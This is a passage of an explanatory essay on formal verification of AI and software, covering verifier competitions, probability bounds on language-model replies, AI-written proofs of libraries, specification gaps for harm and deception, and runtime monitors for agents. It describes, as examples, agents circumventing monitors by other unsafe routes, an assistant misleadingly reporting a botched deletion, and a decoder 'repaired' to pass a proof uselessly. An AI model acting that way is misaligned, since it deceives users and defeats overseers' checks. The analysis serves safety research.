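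These transformers always stop, but some cases are undecidable because the input text can be any length. A text can spell out a solution to an arbitrarily large tiling puzzle, and the transformer can check whether the solution is right. No algorithm can tell in general whether such a puzzle has a solution. With a fixed number of bits, the transformer can represent only finitely many positions, so its position codes eventually repeat and the problem becomes decidable.

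Even with a limit $n$ on the length of the text, the problem may still be extremely hard. If $n$ is written in digits, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, because a few digits can allow an enormously long text. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to write down and check, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, even without assuming that P differs from NP. If $n$ is instead written as $n$ strokes, the problem is only NP-complete, because its description is then at least as long as the text.

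Deployed language models have a limited context and fixed-precision arithmetic, so the relevant obstacle is the amount of computation needed to answer questions about them. Sälzer and colleagues don't cover models that generate text, but part of their reasoning applies to whether a model can produce the forbidden string. A single prompt that produces the string is a short proof that the model can, but the shortest proof that it can't may not be much shorter than a list of every prompt.

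### The trilemma

In March 2026 Agarwal presented the choice facing anyone who wants to verify an AI system as a trilemma. According to the paper, a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three:

- Exact solvers are sound and complete, but in the worst case they take exponential time.
- Bound propagation is sound and fast, but it fails to confirm some properties that are true.
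- A pass mark on a safety benchmark is fast, and it is complete if one counts every system that reaches the mark as safe. It isn't sound, because a dangerous system may also reach it.

Agarwal illustrates the second option with a small network that has two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The requirement was that the output be at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. Interval bounds proved this for a box covering 49% of the region but failed for boxes covering 64% or more. For the whole region, the best lower bound they gave was 0.0002. But the network was correct on only 95% of a grid of points, so the requirement may be false in part of the region, in which case no sound verifier could have certified all of it.

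The trilemma rests on two arguments. One is NP-completeness, and the other is that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, while two systems may agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 when its input exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and it counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 give the same output on every test input outside the gap between the two thresholds.

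This second argument assumes that the verifier only runs the system on chosen inputs. A verifier that can read $\theta$ has the answer at once. Bound propagation reads the weights, which is how a few lines of arithmetic covered infinitely many inputs in the two-neuron example. Agarwal claims that the second barrier would remain even if P equalled NP. That is right for an outsider who can only send prompts to a company's model, but not for the company itself. For verifiers with access to the weights, the trilemma rests only on NP-completeness, which is a claim about the worst case.

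### Trained networks and the worst case

A worst-case result doesn't show whether a particular network is one of the hard cases, and engineers have some control over whether theirs is.

One method is certified training, which adjusts the weights so that a verifier's bounds stay tight. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about them, and it ran out of time on only 5%. That share ranged from 1.3% for the easiest network to 14.3% for the hardest.

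But these networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, which correctly classify well over 90% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One of the six got 83.5% right. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier could prove that the network would still give the correct answer if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. When the permitted change was 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness to that change for 35.5%.

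Some theorems suggest that the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Under the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The textbook on network verification discusses results that extend this theorem to provide a network for which simple interval bounds are also precise. But the network probably has to be exponentially large in the size of the domain, so the results are of little practical help.

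How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its function. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more undecided neurons. So a verifier's failure is weak evidence that the property is difficult or false, because a different network with identical behaviour might be easy to verify.

### ACAS Xu and the verification competition

Formal verification has improved greatly on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. When Katz and colleagues introduced the requirements for these networks, checking a requirement could take anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools completed all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds each, often in a few seconds. They proved that the requirement held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

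Researchers have held the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost and set a time limit for each check. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 30 sets, with 3,618 checks on 553 networks. Many of the checks concern local robustness, where the tool must prove that no change to a particular image's pixels, within a permitted amount, alters the network's classification.

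The following table shows how many checks the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled by proof or counterexample in six of the sets.

| Set of problems | Parameters per network | What the tool must check | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Same class for all points in a box around a sentence's numerical code | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice over ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
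| ViT (image transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness to changes of 1/255 per pixel | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Robustness to small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Robustness to small pixel changes | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Robustness to changes in anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network here, but it had only 18 checks, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. The transformers are more than a thousand times smaller, yet the winner could not solve 77 of their 200 checks. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these transformers, had already simplified them to make verification feasible. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of images correctly. The team had also removed the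 easiest checks, so the result understates what verifiers can do with such networks.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks. This result warrants some caution because the competition doesn't require tools to supply proofs that others can check. The transformer set also leaves out cases with easily found counterexamples, so it isn't suited to exposing false claims. In other sets, the organisers counted ten of ACT's results as incorrect. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one such result, including α,β-CROWN, which had one. A verifier may use a sound method and still give a wrong answer because of a bug in its code. The organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually.

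The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results and settled 3,108 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. AI systems may therefore speed up the development of verifiers, but independently checkable proofs are more desirable when no human has written the verifier's code.

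The safeNLP set comes closest to language. Its networks decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. Rewording a question shouldn't change the result, so the researchers generated variants of each sentence and drew a box around their lists, treated as points in space. The tools had to prove that the small network puts every point in the box in the right class. They found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 requirements, even though the networks had been trained to withstand such variations. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and another rewording might fall outside the box.

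### Bounds on what a language model will write

*BEAVER* instead bounds the probability that a model's response to one prompt obeys a rule. The rule can be anything a program can check on a finished response. BEAVER's developers have tried it on language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

BEAVER explores possible responses as a tree that branches at each token. One run of the model gives the exact probability of every possible next token, and multiplying these along a branch gives the probability of the whole sequence. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable response it has not yet checked, then extends it if it is incomplete or applies the rule to it if it is complete. Suppose the responses found so far that follow the rule have a total probability of 0.60, and those that break it have a total of 0.25. The remaining 0.15 is undecided, so the probability of following the rule is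 between 0.60 and 0.75. These bounds are valid whenever the search stops, and more computation narrows them.

In a revised version of the paper, the developers tested five models on three rules:

- The response must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the archives of the energy company Enron.
- Code written by the model must not match a list of insecure patterns.
- A separate classifier must not rate the response as toxic.

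There were 300 prompts for each rule, and the developers had added instructions designed to provoke violations. Responses were limited to 16 tokens for the rule about email addresses and 32 for the other two, which is about one or two sentences.

The bounds on toxicity were fairly loose. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average lower bound on the probability of a non-toxic response was 0.02 and the average upper bound was 0.24. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.68 and 0.91. The gap between the lower and upper bounds was between 0.21 and 0.39 for all five models. These bounds were much tighter than those from a comparison method that samples responses and adds up the probabilities of those it has seen, which gave bounds of 0.01 and 0.97 for Llama.

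That comparison overstates BEAVER's advantage in precision over sampling, though, because it allows no statistical inference about responses that haven't turned up. BEAVER's maximum of 2,500 runs per prompt is enough to generate about 78 sampled responses of 32 tokens. An ordinary estimate from 78 samples has a 95% margin of error of at most 11 percentage points either way, which is comparable to BEAVER's gap. However, BEAVER usually needed far fewer runs than its maximum, and its bounds are certain, whereas a statistical estimate has some chance of being wrong.

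The developers call a prompt safe if the model obeys the rule with a probability of at least 0.9, so a "safe" prompt can still lead to a violation one time in ten. Even by this standard, BEAVER left 104 of the 300 toxicity prompts undecided for Qwen3-4B and classified only one prompt as safe for Llama. Longer responses would be harder to check because the number of branches grows quickly with length.

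BEAVER can also check how far a model's reasoning predicts its answer. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and people may read it to judge whether the model is safe. In tests on two such models, BEAVER proved that even after reasoning that contained a secure draft of the requested code, the final answer had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. These are definite results about real language models, and they don't depend on the bounds being especially tight.

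All these results concern individual prompts. Sampling prompts at random supports a statistical claim about a wider population of prompts, but not a proof about every prompt.

### The forbidden string again

One run of the model is enough to calculate the probability that the assistant replies to a single prompt with exactly the forbidden string. Running the model on the prompt followed by the string gives the probability of each token in the string, and multiplying these probabilities gives the answer. If the string may appear anywhere in a longer reply, BEAVER can bound the probability that it appears.

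The question is difficult because it concerns every prompt. For most strings, it is easy to show that the answer is "yes", because an assistant that follows instructions will usually repeat a string when asked. A proof matters only if the developers have trained the assistant never to produce the string and want to show that no prompt can make it do so.

Neither kind of tool does that. BEAVER covers many replies to one prompt. The competition's verifiers cover infinitely many inputs, but these are usually very close to a given example. The networks they check are also far smaller than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has about 11,000 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16 and 20 million times as many as the competition's image transformers.

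A faster verifier might make up for some of the difference in size, but the range of inputs is a separate problem. The transformers were checked against barely visible changes to each pixel, and the winning tool still failed on more than a third of the checks. With the forbidden string, every token of the prompt can be any word in the vocabulary. A box containing all of these prompts would be so large that bound propagation would probably prove almost nothing about the output. Splitting the box into individual prompts would bring back the $10^{530}$ cases of exhaustive search.

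A shorter proof would have to use facts about how the model works. Researchers have written such proofs for tiny transformers that perform one simple task, after working out by hand how the network computes its answer.

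## Can harm or honesty be specified, and would a proof hold in the world?

Proofs about large language models remain out of reach, but proofs about ordinary software became much easier to produce in 2026. In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, reported that Anthropic's language model Claude had written proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Compiled code is the sequence of instructions that a processor runs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such proofs used to take experts years. Even if AI systems can now supply them, people still have to decide what to prove and whether the formal model matches the system they care about.

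### Proofs about 123 libraries

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of random inputs and recording the ones that make it fail. Each part of a library needs its own small test program, such as one that reads a file and passes it to an image decoder. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) calls these test programs entry points.

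Every fuzz test has an implicit specification, which is that the program should finish without failing whatever the input. Anthropic turned this into an exact property of each compiled program $P$:

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ under 64 MB, } P \text{ exits normally on } x.$$

A normal exit rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks programmers write into the code). There are more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ inputs of this size, and the proofs cover them all, much as the proof about insertion sort covers every list.

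Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs. Rocq's kernel, the small core that accepts or rejects each step, checked them all, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that this kind of checking makes proofs an ideal job for language models, because if a model makes something up, the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the project took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proof.

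The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, lists several. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination that a fuzzer is unlikely to try. In another, a counter could fall below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its permitted memory. Claude patched bugs that it found and wrote new proofs for the patched code.

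The guarantee assumes that each program runs on a RISC-V processor under Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and only one thread, so that it does one thing at a time. The proofs cover the 239 entry points and don't rule out other bugs in the same libraries. Anthropic is publishing part of the material, including the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications for programs it could not prove correct. It has invited others to check the work, but for now Anthropic is the only source for the figures.

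Finding proofs now takes less labour. The best-known earlier example of formally verified software is seL4, the core of an operating system. Donaldson (2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. When the seL4 team added one feature, redoing the proofs took around a person-year. Claude's proofs average about 750,000 lines per entry point. Their length evidently no longer makes them impractical, though they establish much less than seL4's proofs, which show that the code does exactly what its specification requires.

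An experiment with Claude Mythos 5 suggests that much now depends on the specification, because the model was far better at finding violations of a rule it had been given than at working out the rule itself. The model looked for 21 known logic bugs, which are places where software breaks a rule it should follow. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), it found 8 by writing informal correctness proofs when it had to work out the rule from the code, and all 21 when researchers gave it the rule. The rule may have helped partly by hinting at where to look. The model may also have remembered some of the bugs, since recent Claude models could recall most of the older ones without seeing the code.

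### The debate over program verification

Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about how much a proof about a program is worth. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because their colleagues read the proof, simplify it, teach it and use the result elsewhere, which brings errors to light. They thought nobody would do this for a long, tedious proof about a program. They added that programmers constantly modify real software, and that verifying a modified program may be as hard as verifying the original.

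Dijkstra dismissed the article as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". A more useful reply is that a machine can check a proof that nobody wants to read. Reading Claude's proofs at one line per second, day and night, would take nearly six years, but Rocq can check them without anyone reading them. Modifications also matter less if an AI model can quickly write a new proof.

People still have to read the specification, though. Anthropic's FlashProve is a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. The developers used Lean, another proof assistant, to prove that the protocol is sound. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.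 Someone has to check the Lean statements by hand to find out. De Millo and colleagues were right that trust needs human readers, but today those readers can focus on what the theorem states instead of its proof.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that a correctness proof cannot establish that a program's model of the world fits the world. The program acts on that model, and the proof compares the program with a specification written in terms of the same model. For example, in October 1960 an American early-warning system in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack because its radar had detected the rising moon, which the designers had not considered. A proof that the system met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm.

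In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that a proof can never guarantee what a physical machine will do, because we can prove facts about an abstract machine but have to learn from experience how a real one behaves. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal that the article was "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Critics objected that researchers in verification already knew that their proofs concerned models. An engineer's calculations about a bridge also concern a model, and they are still worth doing.

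Fetzer's conclusion is correct, but it applies equally to a pocket calculator and a nuclear early-warning system, so it doesn't help anyone tell a small modelling gap from a large one. It is more useful to ask how thoroughly people have tested the model and whether they built the system to match it. Processor designers start with a written description of what each instruction should do and build hardware to match, which keeps the modelling gap small, though not zero. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly accessing the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A program can therefore corrupt data that it provably never writes to. Nobody designed human bodies or societies to match a written description, so a formal model of them is much more likely to be wrong.

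### Modelling gaps in software

Even within software, a proof may leave out something the program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes tests of a program with a correctness proof in Lean. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is good evidence that the proofs had worked. But they exposed two bugs outside the part the proofs covered. At least one was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

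Proving facts about compiled code removes the assumption that the compiler translated the source code correctly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for working on compiled programs, and reports a proof that covers a whole Linux process on an x86 processor. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Anthropic's proofs are about RISC-V programs. The same library compiled for x86 is a different sequence of instructions, so strictly speaking, the proofs don't cover the copies that most people run.

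The modelling gap can be much larger when an AI writes the formal model as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked Claude to model part of Etcd, a database that keeps several copies of its data in agreement by a method called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. Its version passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real software.

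Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in emphasising the difficulty, but these figures come from other researchers. Tolmach and Klaus recommend generating the formal model automatically from the code, ideally with a translator proved correct. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results, which catches some errors but doesn't prove the two equivalent.

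### Specifying "no memory error"

Even a perfect formal model would not close the specification gap. The gap is easiest to close when the property concerns only what happens inside the computer, as with memory errors.

Suppose a programmer defines a memory error as any access outside the program's own memory. The specification is then that, for every input $x$ and every step $t$,

$$\text{address}(x, t) \in \text{the program's memory}.$$

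The encryption software OpenSSL would usually have met this specification despite Heartbleed, a bug that researchers discovered in it in 2014. An attacker could send a server a short message and claim that it was much longer. The server then sent back the message along with up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which sometimes included passwords. That memory usually belonged to the program itself.

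A better specification requires each access to stay within the block of memory reserved for that piece of data. This rules out Heartbleed, and it still refers only to addresses and blocks, so people can state it exactly and agree on what it means. But it doesn't require the program to be useful. An image decoder that rejected every image would have no memory errors and would always exit normally. If an AI model repaired a decoder this way, the no-crash property could still be proved even though the decoder had become useless.

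### Specifying "gives no dangerous advice"

The easiest specification to write for an assistant that gives medical advice is a rule about text, such as a ban on recommending more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, the usual maximum for a healthy adult. But 4 grams may be too much for someone with liver disease, and a rule that blocks every mention of a larger dose would also block a warning that 10 grams can be fatal. The rule therefore needs information about the user and a definition of "recommend".

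A rule about consequences comes closer to what people mean by danger. For a user $u$ and a reply $r$, one could require

$$P(\text{harm} \mid u, r) - P(\text{harm} \mid u, r_0) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $r_0$ is another reply used for comparison and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The probabilities depend on the user's health and on what the user does after reading the reply, so a verifier would need a model of both. The choice of $r_0$ matters as well. If $r_0$ is a refusal to answer, poor advice may pass because no advice would have been worse. If $r_0$ is the best advice that any doctor could give, most replies will fail. "Harm" also needs a definition that weighs, say, the risks of an operation against the pain of going without it, and patients with the same condition make different choices.

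Another option is to train a classifier on examples that people have labelled as safe or dangerous. The specification then requires the classifier to rate every reply as safe. This requirement is exact, and a filter can enforce it, as in Melo and colleagues' proposal. But the proof covers only the classifier's ratings, so if the classifier rates a dangerous reply as safe, the user receives dangerous advice even though the proof is valid.

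### Specifying "does not deceive"

Deception is harder still to specify, and a ban on false statements would not capture it. One alternative is that the assistant may assert only what it believes:

$$\text{asserts}(s) \rightarrow \text{believes}(s).$$

A rule that an assistant must say only what it believes permits honest mistakes, but checking it requires some way to identify beliefs from the model's weights and neuron values. The rule also allows misleading truths. Suppose the assistant has deleted the wrong folder and the user asks how the job went. If it replies "All the steps finished without an error message", it may believe every word and still mislead the user.

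*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) formally defines deception as intentionally causing someone to believe a false claim that the agent doesn't itself believe. The test for intention is to imagine that the person would come to believe the claim whatever the agent did. If another action would then have served the agent just as well, the agent acted partly to produce the belief.

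The definition applies to a causal diagram that includes the agent's possible actions, what the other person can observe, and how much the agent values each outcome. The designer of a card-playing program can fill in all of this. Researchers have no agreed way to determine how much a language-model assistant values each outcome. Two researchers who filled in different values could reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant, and a proof based on either diagram would be valid. So people can write a formula for deception, but they don't know how to establish that its terms correspond to anything in the network.

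### AI-written specifications

An AI system that writes the specification too can get it wrong. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark that tests how faithfully AI models translate mathematics into formal language. The input deliberately included the false statement that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The correct value is 45, because $3^{x+2} = 9 \cdot 3^x$. The AI model translated the statement into Lean but declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

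In another study they cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. A proof checker cannot catch such errors because it has access only to the formal statement. People can compare the two versions, at least when the original is precise, but there is no precise original for "dangerous advice". Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers also cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using their software.

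### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers believe that engineers can manage both gaps by making every assumption explicit. The framework that David Dalrymple and colleagues propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on a world model $W$, which uses probabilities where the effects of an action are uncertain, and a safety specification $\varphi$. The verifier then produces a certificate, such as a proof that

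$$P_W(\varphi \mid \text{the system's actions}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Take a driverless forklift in a warehouse. Its world model assumes that the forklift moves at 2 metres per second and can stop in one second, within 1 metre. It also assumes that people walk no faster than 2 metres per second. The specification is that the forklift must never touch anyone while moving, and the controller brakes as soon as a person comes within 4 metres. While it stops, the forklift covers 1 metre and the person at most 2, which leaves a gap of at least 1 metre and proves that the controller meets the specification.

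The proof doesn't apply if someone runs towards the forklift at 4 metres per second, because the person and the forklift then cover 5 metres between them. It also doesn't apply if someone steps out from behind a shelf 2 metres away. The designers can use a more cautious world model that allows for people running at 10 metres per second. But the forklift would then have to brake when someone is 12 metres away to keep the same gap, and it would hardly move in a busy warehouse.

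Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) make stronger claims in *Provably Safe Systems*, whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". They argue that even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible, so people should run powerful AI only on hardware and software that provably obey certain rules. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that stop working after a set time or outside a permitted area, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. They expect AI systems to find many of the necessary proofs, and the work by Anthropic and Theorem supports that expectation.

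### Mars landers and viruses

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. He gives the example of Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail. The guarantee did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

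His other main example is DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verifier could prove, for a given machine and sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone requires simulating an entire human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed measurements of the body. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data came to 1.4 petabytes.

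Dickson sets the standard higher than a safety proof requires. A proof can use a cautious bound instead of an exact prediction, as the forklift proof doesn't predict where anyone will walk. But nobody knows of a bound for viruses that excludes the dangerous ones and still lets researchers make harmless sequences. Dickson also doubts that AI will improve these models in time to help. Claude's proofs make it easier to reason about a formal model, but not to build an accurate model of the body, so they are not evidence against him on this point.

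Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also criticises the DNA proposal, which he thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He develops a widely used testing tool and regards formal verification as a useful part of a wider portfolio. He objects to guaranteed safe AI more generally because a world model only moves the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to identify the threats directly and explain why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

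Stating assumptions explicitly is more useful than this objection implies. A warehouse manager can check whether people ever run near the forklift, and knows to check because the proof assumes they don't. Hatfield-Dodds's criticism is much stronger for a system that interacts with the public, because the list of assumptions would be very long and many of them would concern human behaviour that nobody can describe accurately.

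He also argues that a model's weights are far too complicated to verify. This is true of current methods, but the proposal doesn't always require verifying the weights. An AI system could design a simple controller for the forklift, and the verifier would need to examine only the controller. Hatfield-Dodds responds to such ideas that conventional software will not match machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is best. Someone can also turn a harmless tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and following its answers. Verified software may therefore reduce the number of tasks that need an unverified AI model, but it is unlikely to eliminate them.

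### Narrower guarantees

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that Dickson attacks a much broader property than they need. A DNA synthesiser doesn't have to predict the effect of every virus. It could instead follow a rule about a list $L$ of known pathogens:

$$\text{if the machine makes } d, \text{ then } d \text{ shares no stretch of 50 letters with any } p \in L.$$

This is a property of the machine's software, so engineers could plausibly prove it today without any biology. But the specification gap remains, because the list cannot include a pathogen nobody has discovered. A customer might also order shorter pieces and join them together. Since DNA has several codes for most of the building blocks of proteins, someone could change many of the letters and still obtain the same protein. The engineers could compare proteins as well as letters, but this covers only the evasions they have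 thought of.

The reply is convincing for rules like this one, but Dalrymple and colleagues did propose the broader goal that the critics attack, which is to bound the risk of harmful use. Dickson's objection to that proposal remains unanswered, and proving the narrower rule would not show that the machine's products are safe.

An outside evaluator could use FlashProve to confirm that a company is serving the same language model that the evaluator tested, and not a cheaper one. The proof doesn't establish whether the model's reply is true or safe. FlashProve's developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds to check. Generating proofs had an overhead of about 72 times per GPU (the type of processor that runs most AI models), compared with running the model in the usual way.

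### Guaranteed safe AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with £59 million in funding and Dalrymple as programme director. Its original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check the actions of other AI systems in areas such as power grids. The gatekeeper would need an accurate model of the physical system and a specification of what could go wrong.

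The proofs that researchers have produced so far mostly concern software. ARIA also funds Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. Donaldson, one of its leaders, describes a plan to use AI and proof assistants to build formally verified infrastructure for serving language models. He had seen formal methods struggle to scale, but he considers the AI models of late 2025 much better at writing proofs than earlier ones. Verified infrastructure could make it harder to steal a model's weights or tamper with its replies, but it would not constrain what the model writes when everything works as intended.

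No comparable guarantee exists for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found progress on checking individual actions, but no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task.

### Specifications for agents' actions

An agent acts through tools. To delete a file, for instance, it sends a command to the surrounding software, which carries it out. The software can examine each command before running it, so people can write specifications in terms of commands without defining harm or intention.

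Researchers often use temporal logic, which adds symbols for order in time to ordinary logic. If $A$ is the set of files in the folder that the user named, the specification for deletion is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{delete}(f) \rightarrow f \in A\big),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step". Another useful rule is that nobody's data may be read until that person has logged in:

$$\neg\,\text{read} \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{login},$$

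where $\mathbf{W}$ means that the condition on the left must hold unless and until the one on the right does. A program called a runtime monitor checks the commands one by one and blocks any that would break a rule. As with the filter for the forbidden string, a proof about the monitor covers the whole assistant if every command passes through it.

Such rules are easier to write than a definition of harm, but they can miss what the user meant. An assistant that may not delete a file might overwrite it with an empty one, or write a script that deletes it. Designers can restrict these actions too, and running scripts in an isolated copy of the system guards against many of them at once. But an assistant that cannot change any files is much less useful.

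Dantas and colleagues measure this trade-off by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without breaking the rules. An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, but its safe success rate is zero. In one study of agents handling customer transactions, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. The researchers call this the "verifier tax".

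The result comes from a single study, and other agents might do better. In a study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest grade of certainty to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims, so these percentages are best read as early results from particular tests. Still, checking actions one at a time may not be enough. An assistant may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an email, but the user may not want it to read the file and then send an email. A specification can forbid that sequence if someone has thought of it.

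Users could state their rules in English and let a language model translate them, but on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Developers can avoid much of this problem by writing a few rules themselves and checking them carefully. For example, they can allow the assistant to email only addresses that the user has approved. A monitor can enforce that rule exactly, but an email to an approved address may still be misleading, and the developers have no formal rule against that.

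## Can a formal argument weaker than proof do the job?

Runtime monitors check only a language model's commands, which avoids the difficulty of verifying the model itself. Predicting what the model will do requires reasoning about its weights, and nobody can yet do that with proofs for a model of useful size. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to reason about the weights without requiring the certainty of a proof. It hopes to calculate, for example, how often a model will do something catastrophic, even if this is too rare to turn up in tests. Such a calculation is weaker than a proof because a later discovery could overturn it. But a trustworthy number would still answer the question of how often an assistant gives dangerous advice.

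### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports an ARC-funded experiment on how short a proof about a neural network can be. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

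The researchers studied the networks' weights and found that all the networks worked in much the same way. Raising a number by one multiplied its weight in the attention mechanism's average by about 3.4, so the largest number got most of the weight. The rest of the network then copied that number to the output.

The researchers used this description to construct 102 kinds of proof that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. They measured the length of a proof by the amount of arithmetic a computer needs to carry it out. Three of them show the trade-off:

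| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simple inputs | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check groups of simple inputs together | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof that checks only simple inputs works because, for these transformers, an input with four different numbers is a kind of mixture of inputs with at most three. If the network is right on all of those, it is right on the mixture too. The shortest of the three proofs goes further and assumes the worst about every number well below the largest. This makes it 16 times shorter, but the accuracy it guarantees is 25 percentage points lower. Some of the other proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, which is correct but too low to be useful.

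Gross and colleagues trace these losses to small errors that have no pattern. The attention calculation multiplies four matrices (tables of numbers), each close to a much simpler one. Replacing the whole product with a simple version does little harm. But if a proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes the resulting errors combine in the worst possible way, its bound on the total error is orders of magnitude too large.

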